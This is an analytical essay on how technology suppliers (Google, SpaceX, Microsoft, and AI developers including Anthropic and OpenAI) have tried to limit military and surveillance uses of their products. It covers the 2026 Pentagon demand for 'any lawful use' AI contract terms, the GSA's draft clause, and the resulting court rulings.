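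Google described its analysis of drone video for the Pentagon as non-offensive. Many of its staff doubted that this limit meant much, because the Pentagon could use better analysis to choose targets. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April 2018. On 1 June, Google said it would let the contract expire the following March.

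Google probably could not have enforced a ban on offensive use while it worked on Project Maven. Its software marked objects for human analysts, and the company had few ways to learn what commanders did with the results. It could only withdraw, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find another supplier.

A new vendor took over in 2019. The Intercept (2019) reports that Google's ethics reviewers approved the company, which was to use Google's ordinary cloud service for some of the work. Palantir, a data analysis company, later became the main supplier. It won a $480 million contract for the Maven system in 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to nearly $1.3 billion.

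Google kept its own staff off Project Maven, but it lost the work and the Pentagon continued without it. Their rift was brief. In 2022 Google was one of four companies that won shares of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion, and in 2025 it dropped the pledge not to develop AI for weapons that it had made after the Maven protest.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX was in a much stronger position in Ukraine. It sent terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, soon after Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to rely on them for communication and for flying drones. Ukraine had no viable alternative, according to Fortune (2023).

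Starlink's terms stated that the service was not "designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry", according to Fox Business' *SpaceX limits Ukraine’s military use of Starlink satellite business*. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that Ukraine's army could use Starlink for ordinary communications but not for drones that attacked Russian forces. SpaceNews reported that she attributed the limit to the agreement every customer signs and admitted that SpaceX had not thought much beforehand about how Ukraine might use the service.

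SpaceX could enforce the limit technically because its satellites have to locate a terminal to serve it, which lets the company block service by area or by terminal. Shotwell confirmed that SpaceX had taken steps against the use with drones but would not describe them, according to KSL's *SpaceX admits limiting internet access for Ukraine's military*. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who controls the company, had refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In early 2026, when Russian forces were putting smuggled terminals on their own drones, SpaceX limited the travel speed at which terminals in Ukraine would work and helped the government block unregistered ones.

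Ukrainian officials told reporters in 2023 that they were looking for alternatives to Starlink. In June 2023 the Pentagon agreed to buy Starlink service for Ukraine, but it refused to disclose the price, scope or timeline (Palerm, 2023, *SpaceX pentagon contract for Ukraine*). The *New York Times* reported the next month that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work.

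If that report is right, SpaceX dropped its condition for those terminals and handed the decision to a government that was willing to pay. Until then, the condition had held at least in part, and it had stopped one operation at Crimea. SpaceX may not have minded much, because Musk had worried publicly about his company taking part in acts of war, and the new arrangement moved the responsibility to the Pentagon. But a developer that thinks its model is unfit for autonomous weapons would not solve that problem by letting the government decide when to use it.

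### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, had used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for such surveillance by storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls there. The *Guardian*'s *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the collection held up to 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre and that the programme lasted three years. Sources in the unit said that officers had also used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

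Microsoft could switch the service off, but it had trouble seeing how its customer was using it because it does not look at customers' content, even when investigating a possible breach. After an earlier report about the Israeli military's use of Azure, it reviewed the matter and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of a breach. The journalists had sources that Microsoft lacked. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the *Guardian* for information the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

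The second review, by an outside law firm, used Microsoft's business records, including accounts and staff emails. These supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including that the Israeli defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled the subscriptions involved. It continued to provide Israel with other services, including cybersecurity.

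By then the unit had probably moved the recordings. The Guardian reports that they left the Netherlands within days of the August article and that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered its questions about this. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that Israeli officials told local media they had backed up the data and lost no operational capability, though they had an obvious reason to say so. *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (2026), published by The Yeshiva World, a less established outlet, reports that Microsoft's restrictions have complicated the authentication of recordings for an American prosecution, which would suggest that the move caused some difficulty.

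Microsoft enforced its condition by ending the service. Israel appears to have evaded the condition, although no outside party has confirmed that the surveillance continued on another cloud. The seven weeks between the article and the announcement helped Israel, because a customer that knows a review is under way can use the time to copy its data.

Leaked documents that the *Guardian* and its partners reported in October 2025 indicate that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with two other suppliers, Google and Amazon, forbids them to cut off Israeli agencies, even if the agencies break the companies' usual terms. A state with enough bargaining power can thus remove a supplier's power to stop a use before a dispute arises.

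In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, from June 2026, Microsoft promises to make stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and to re-examine how it oversees employees who hold foreign security clearances. The *Guardian* had reported that executives were concerned some staff in Israel might not have been fully open about what they knew. EFF, a digital rights group, cites May 2026 reports that Microsoft had fired the head of its Israeli business. The promised changes put more weight on deciding whom to supply, which is sensible for a company that can't see how customers later use its products.

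### Control after sale and the availability of substitutes

| Supplier | Means of noticing a breach | Means of stopping it after sale | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug makers | Tracing sales, until states made them secret | Lawsuits and refusing further orders | Scarce at first, then compounded drugs and gas | Most makers kept the condition, and states went round it |
| Google | Very limited | Leaving the project | Several rival contractors | It held for Google, which lost the work, and the Pentagon went round it |
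| SpaceX | Location and speed of each terminal | Switching off service | No adequate one in 2023 | It held in part, then SpaceX apparently dropped it for some terminals |
| Microsoft | Business records and outside reports | Switching off service | Other large clouds | It held, and Israel apparently went round it |

A supplier's control over its product after sale determines whether it can keep that product out of a particular use. Stopping the use altogether depends more on whether the state can find a substitute. Microsoft had almost complete control over its servers, but it may have changed little except where the data was stored. The drug makers had hardly any control over a drug once a prison had it, yet they delayed executions for years in some states because almost every other maker refused too.

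This kind of scarcity is easily lost. It lasted with the drugs because the prison market was tiny and the publicity was terrible, so no large manufacturer had much to gain from selling to prisons. Military AI contracts are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so if one developer refuses, its competitors have a strong reason to accept. When SpaceX had something that nobody else could supply, it ended up with a contract that moved control to the Pentagon. An AI developer with the only adequate model could expect a similar offer, or a threat under the Defense Production Act.

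A hosted AI model resembles Starlink or Azure because the developer can switch it off. A model on a government's own systems, like Claude at the Department of War, is closer to a vial of an execution drug that a prison already holds. In one way the developer is worse off than the drug makers were, because prisons had to keep buying drugs as their supplies ran out or expired. Arkansas ran out, and Nevada's midazolam was about to expire when the court dismissed the case. A government that already has a working model needs to buy again only when it wants a better one.

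No government in these cases both urgently needed the product and had the legal power to compel its supply. SpaceX and Microsoft are American companies, and their disputes were over use by foreign armed forces. The drug companies mostly faced individual states, which could not use the Defense Production Act. Google and Apple faced the federal government, but the Pentagon could easily replace Google, and the FBI no longer needed Apple once someone else offered a way into the San Bernardino iPhone.

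These are also only the disputes that became public, through employees, journalists or lawsuits. Working through a contractor hid Google's part in Maven until staff objected. Unit 8200's programme ran for about three years before outsiders described it. A supplier that grants an exception has no reason to announce it, so published cases probably make conditions look more durable than they are. There is some bias the other way, because an agency that reads a usage policy and drops its plan also leaves no public record, but this probably happens less often when the agency cares about the use.

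Microsoft said in its summary that it gave the Israeli government emergency help beyond its standard commercial terms to find hostages in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It said it approved some requests and refused others, but did not disclose what any of them were.

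## AI contracts and the demand for any lawful use

Around the turn of 2026 the Pentagon demanded that four American AI developers accept a contract term allowing any lawful use of their models. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI signed agreements, and Anthropic refused. Because the customer and the demand were nearly the same, these cases are easier to compare with one another than with cases involving a drug maker or a satellite company.

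### The normal rule for buying software

US agencies usually buy software on the seller's terms. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.212 Computer software* (2026) requires them to acquire commercial programs under "licenses customarily provided to the public", to the extent the licences fit federal law and the government's needs. The Pentagon's version of the rule, *227.7202-1 Policy*, is almost identical. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that a developer's usage policy therefore applies by default when an agency buys a commercial model. The agency can ask for broader rights, but the developer has to agree and will often want something in return.

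The default can be hard to change. Many agencies get AI, such as Microsoft's Copilot, as an addition to software they already license, and would have to reopen the whole agreement to change the AI terms. Others order through contracts negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main civilian purchasing agency, and generally can't override a usage policy that GSA has accepted.

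The rule's reference to the government's needs weakens a developer's position, because an agency that wants a use the customary licence forbids can say the licence doesn't meet its needs. The agency may then negotiate a different licence or buy a different product, but the rule doesn't let it rewrite the licence on its own.

The Pentagon's main agreements with AI developers fell outside this rule. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July, each worth up to $200 million. These were prototype agreements known as "other transactions", so the parties could negotiate their own terms.

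The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of these contracts and later amendments, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The government had blacked out many passages. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon was also paying them to forecast risks because, according to the contracts, AI companies could help the department understand the dangers of coming models.

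Anthropic's limits caused no visible trouble at that stage. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company's usage policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance with those two restrictions in place, after 18 months of vetting. The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's original contract had no clause allowing all lawful use, and that such explicit language is unusual in defence contracts.

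### The demand and the case for it

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a general policy when he ordered officials, in a memorandum on AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Tillipman (2026) reports in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that they had 180 days to do so, which put the deadline in early July. Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical limits as well as contract terms, since a filter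 that blocks a lawful request is a constraint even if the contract doesn't mention it.

Hegseth's main argument was about who should make military decisions. At the meeting on 24 February he told Anthropic's executives that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it. Voters elect the president and Congress but have no say in who runs an AI company. If a developer can forbid a lawful operation, it takes over part of a decision that belongs to officials who answer to the public. Musk's refusal to switch on Starlink coverage near Crimea is an example of what worries these officials.

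Amodei accepted much of this. Two days later he wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". A limit in a contract differs from a veto in the middle of an operation because the customer knows about it before signing and can buy another product for the excluded use. Anthropic also had no way to impose a veto like Musk's, because it couldn't switch off Claude on the department's systems.

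This reply is weaker when there is no other product to buy. According to thezvi, OpenAI and xAI had already signed contracts, but their models weren't ready, so Claude was still the only model running on classified networks. For a while, Anthropic's terms therefore limited what the military could do with any advanced model on those networks. But Hegseth's argument has a weakness too, because until a court rules, a use is "lawful" if the department's own lawyers think so, and their opinion is very different from a decision by elected legislators.

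Amodei also argued that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He made this argument in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, with whom he exchanged draft contract language from December to March. He wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic thought that in surveillance the model might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

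The Pentagon could reply that it tests weapons itself and knows far more about war than Anthropic does. Developers are also not neutral judges of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the research organisation AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that developers have so far offered little evidence for their risk forecasts and tend to emphasise dangers that suit them. The Pentagon might therefore treat a developer's warnings as advice, as it did in the July 2025 contracts, and keep the final decision.

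Reliability also explains Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare well, but not its limit on surveillance. The company would have less reason to forbid autonomous warfare if a later model could do it reliably. Better models would make its concern about surveillance more serious, because Anthropic believed that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

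### Four answers

| Developer | Response to the demand | Limits the developer has stated | Evidence about the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | Emails and testimony in a court record |
| OpenAI | Accepted, with qualifications | No mass domestic surveillance, direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | Published excerpts and heavily redacted contracts |
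| Google | Reportedly accepted | No domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" | One anonymous source and a company statement |
| xAI | Signed a deal for classified networks | None made public | Very little |

The other three developers had also hesitated. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported on 19 February that they were negotiating with the Pentagon and debating the terms internally.

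OpenAI announced its agreement hours after Hegseth said he would exclude Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the central term: "The Department of War may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". The sentence goes on to require that use be consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Further terms deal with particular uses:

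- The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.
- In intelligence work, the department must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and with several surveillance laws.
- The department may use the system for domestic law enforcement only as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts policing by the military, and other laws permit.

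The announcement drew strong criticism. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. On 2 March OpenAI published an additional term barring the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

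The Pentagon accepted a limit on surveillance from OpenAI within days of rejecting Anthropic's. Tillipman thinks the difference lies in who interprets the limit. Anthropic wanted exceptions that would apply even to uses the government considered lawful, whereas OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the government interprets. OpenAI may also have had more bargaining power, because the Pentagon had just decided to remove its only supplier on classified networks. Hostility towards Anthropic may have mattered too, since a court later found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. The remaining gap between the Pentagon and Anthropic could have been fairly small. Even after acting against Anthropic, the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract and told the company "we are very close here".

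The documents that The Intercept obtained include an amendment, dated 27 February, that lets OpenAI's engineers work alongside military commands. It has a section called "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section. But The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, so it is too early to conclude that OpenAI got more oversight than they did.

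In another document, the Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that this was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the wording after the company rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. If OpenAI's account is right, this is a rare example of a developer refusing a demand from the Pentagon and keeping it as a customer.

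Less is known about Google, which made its deal in April. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the reported phrase "any lawful government purpose" comes from one anonymous source and that Google has never confirmed its terms. In Axios's *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to a consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". That wording seems to allow autonomous weapons, and perhaps domestic mass surveillance, with some oversight. Critics told Axios that such commitments depend on contract language that isn't legally binding.

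Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* confirms only that xAI made a classified agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". Altman was guessing, but even the possibility of such a competitor makes it harder for any developer to insist on limits.

The Pentagon then signed up more suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements for classified networks with seven companies. DW lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source AI. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", according to The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms*. On 31 August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's internal portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT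 join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

Replacing Claude took longer than signing the contracts, and the Pentagon was still using it in late April. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was about to finish the move, roughly seven months after the break and slightly later than the six months the government had planned. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its model out of future work on the Pentagon's terms, but it inconvenienced the Pentagon only temporarily.

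Anthropic could also argue that a supplier may decline work. The drug makers did so when they stopped selling to prisons, and few people thought they owed the states an explanation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. A reasonable objection is that a military can't give up a tool overnight once its operations depend on it. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement. This dependence is a good argument for a long handover, but it doesn't show that a supplier must agree in advance to every lawful use.

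Punishing a refusal also hurts the government. Tillipman warns in Washington Technology that companies afraid to negotiate will accept whatever officials propose, even terms that are inadequate for either side.

### Whether restating the law adds anything

Most of OpenAI's published limits refer to laws and policies that the Pentagon must follow anyway. The limits can still be useful because they give OpenAI its own legal claim. The company generally couldn't sue over someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could argue that the Pentagon had broken the contract. OpenAI says it could also terminate the agreement.

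Both remedies are slow. In an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. The parties to an "other transaction" have only the dispute procedures they agreed on. Termination can prevent further misuse, but only after the military has done what the developer objected to.

OpenAI also says that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon can't gain wider rights by loosening them later. If so, the contract does more than restate the law. The best evidence for OpenAI's claim is that the contract cites the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, by its date, 25 January 2023. Tillipman finds this suggestive but not conclusive, because OpenAI hasn't published the full contract.

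*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that on 5 June President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days. If the new version allowed more autonomy, OpenAI and the Pentagon might disagree about which version governed their contract.

Even the 2023 version of the directive gives the military a lot of discretion. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to control the weapon throughout. A commander could assess the situation and launch a weapon that then operates autonomously. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the directive's review process for an urgent military need. OpenAI's term on autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy "requires human control", so it will rarely prevent anything if the rules rarely require control throughout.

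OpenAI also relies on a technical limit. It provides its models only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. This limit is probably more dependable than a reference to department policy. But it may not cover every case, since a model in a data centre might be able to choose targets for a weapon over a communications link.

The surveillance term from March adds more, because its ban on deliberate tracking with purchased personal data could exclude something that is currently lawful. US agencies have been able to buy some data, such as phone location records, that they might need a warrant to collect directly. But the term begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", and Tillipman finds it unclear whether that phrase limits the ban or merely supports it. She also objects to the word "intentionally", which may leave out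 information about Americans that the system gathers as a by-product of another task. That is close to the failure that worried Anthropic.

OpenAI's most practical protection may be what it calls its safety stack, the monitoring programs and filters it runs around the model. The company says it keeps "full discretion" over them. If so, OpenAI can block a request immediately, whereas Anthropic could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor intervene. Tillipman points out the irony that the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's contractual limits as a private constraint, then accepted a deal that may give OpenAI more control in practice.

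Nobody outside the two parties can tell what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful request. The published language permits all lawful purposes and mentions safety protocols, but does not establish which has priority. Hegseth's instruction to use models free from such constraints suggests the Pentagon would want such requests fulfilled. Altman seemed to think the arrangement depended on bargaining power. He told employees he hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government willing to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". On that view, the protection could weaken as soon as a rival had an equally good model with fewer filters.

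### The clause for civilian agencies

In March 2026, GSA proposed a similar demand for civilian purchasing. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Under the draft, a system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a company's discretionary policies.

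The clause would have overridden conflicting commercial terms. It would also have made the main contractor responsible for the compliance of any AI company supplying it, so a developer couldn't have avoided the clause by selling through a reseller.

The draft, however, expressly did not require a developer to retrain a model or change its weights, so it appears to have targeted usage policies and outside filters more than trained refusals. In that respect it required less than an order under the Defense Production Act to retrain Claude would have. It also let an agency and a contractor agree to revise the licence for a particular order, which might have allowed a developer with a strong bargaining position to restore some restrictions.

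GSA removed both disputed provisions in a revision published on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new licence covered only the purposes and work defined in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed for that work. The revision was stricter, however, in requiring contractors to "ensure" that a model followed principles of truthfulness and political neutrality. The three lawyers thought this could cause problems for companies whose AI suppliers build in content moderation or safety policies.

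The March draft provoked strong objections from industry, including to the unlimited licence. Tillipman criticised the draft for trying to control the vendor's product when its proper purpose was to protect the government's data. Her *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (2026) calls the June version a dramatic improvement, but warns that any departure from commercial terms has drawbacks. A supplier may have to build separate systems and obtain new commitments from its own suppliers, and some may decide not to sell to the government at all.

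GSA issued the final version of the clause in late September as a class deviation, which changes the agency's purchasing rules without waiting for formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that it includes changes industry groups had requested. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors now need only make "reasonable efforts" to keep a model factual and objective. In describing the changes since June, she does not report that GSA restored the any-lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals.

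The government can suspend its use of a model at any time, and a contractor must report within seven days any change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails. GSA evidently sees weaker guardrails as a possible risk, while Hegseth's memorandum treats vendors' limits mainly as an obstacle.

The final clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A usage policy therefore wouldn't apply where it contradicted the clause, but its limits on subjects the clause doesn't address presumably would. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with public comment, so the wording could change again.

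GSA backed down, but the Pentagon did not. One likely reason is that GSA made its demand publicly to a whole industry, whose members could object together. The Pentagon negotiated separately with a few developers, each of which knew a rival might accept. Civilian agencies also have less need for the uses that developers most often forbid, so GSA probably gave up less by dropping the demand.

### Proposals in Congress

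Tillipman argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Congress and the courts should settle these questions. A contract binds only the parties to it, and they can change it quickly, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did after a weekend of criticism. A law against a particular use would bind the Pentagon whichever developer it bought from, so a developer that refused that use would no longer lose business to a less scrupulous competitor.

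Congress may not act. Axios described it in April as stalling on military AI. Detailed rules can also become outdated within a year or two, which is why Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress consider an expiry date for any strict provisions. Until Congress legislates, contract terms may be the only additional limits available, even if they are a poor substitute for legislation.

Congress has begun to set rules for military AI in the annual defence authorisation bills. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09. It also requires the Pentagon to have a standard method for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. Developers release new models several times a year, so some of those systems may be obsolete before the Pentagon assesses them under the new method.

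As of July 2026, the House and Senate had different proposals on autonomous weapons for the 2027 bill. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate version goes further by setting detailed minimum requirements, but it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and doesn't directly address the existing power to waive reviews. Both versions also include provisions promoting competition in AI procurement, which could make it easier for the Pentagon to replace a developer that refuses its terms.

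The weapons proposals would cover only one of Anthropic's two concerns. They would regulate the Pentagon's conduct but would not establish whether a supplier may add its own limits. A developer could still think its model unfit for a weapon that Congress had allowed. But stricter laws would make an any-lawful-use term easier for developers to accept, because fewer of the uses they object to would be lawful.

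## What the courts decided in the Anthropic cases

Anthropic sued over the government's response to its refusal, and two courts reached opposite results within a month. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three appeal judges on the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain. The two courts applied different statutes, so both rulings can be in force at once, but they also disagreed about why the government had acted.

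### From the ultimatum to the lawsuits

The meeting on 24 February was about Anthropic's two remaining limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on an Anthropic executive's description of the meeting, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He mentioned an order under the Defense Production Act as an alternative.

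Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company. He added that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as their own accounts.

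Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and an internal message at the State Department told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

The Pentagon made its formal findings afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, who was still negotiating the contract with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Officials then had 180 days to remove the company's products.

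| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The 2011 defence authorisation act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
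| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless national security is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Under both statutes the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because no single court could review both designations. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation, which was made under a different statute, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk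 of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtained vital technology during a conflict. In the meantime, the Pentagon continued to exclude Anthropic under the second designation.

### Judge Lin on retaliation

Under the First Amendment, the government can turn down a supplier's terms but generally can't punish the supplier for its opinions. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

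Lin found most of the evidence of motive in the officials' words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written that the risk grew when the company began behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought that announcing the punishment on social media before anyone had done the required assessment made little sense except as a way to make a public example of Anthropic.

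The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't believe this, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a high security clearance and praised its product. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language. Lin thought the government might well have made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it.

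Lin's reasoning is weak at one step, where she inferred that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms. She based this on the government lawyers' argument in court that the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed. But Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare the company if it accepted, and what lawyers argued months later is poor evidence of what he would have done in February.

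The breadth of the measures is better evidence for her conclusion, because a wish for different contract terms doesn't explain why the federal housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a military supplier could not buy it for unrelated work. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic, and did not try to defend it.

Courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this principle did not apply, because a customer who wants to change suppliers does not need to forbid other companies from dealing with the old one. She added that the government would have lost even if the principle had applied.

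### Judge Lin on notice and the statute

Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The Constitution doesn't protect reputation by itself, but it requires a fair procedure when the government both stigmatises a company and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had applied this rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company".

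In Anthropic's case, a hearing could have changed the Pentagon's view of the facts. Michael's memo warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, which the government did not dispute in court. The government's lawyers instead argued that Anthropic might hide harmful changes in a future version. Lin answered that the department tests every new model and decides when to deploy it, so this danger was not urgent enough to justify skipping the hearing.

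The judge held that section 3252 concerns covert acts by hostile parties. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

Michael had also claimed that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which the company said the department would have to call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably find that requirement unworkable, but the Pentagon was free to reject an offer that included it. Michael's account gives no sign that Anthropic planned to interfere with anything.

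The Pentagon had broken procedural rules too. Its regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company he was assessing. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, although the statute required them to.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. Her decision left the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The Pentagon could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, for example because it wanted a term allowing any lawful use. The ruling therefore protects a developer only against punishment for defending its conditions.

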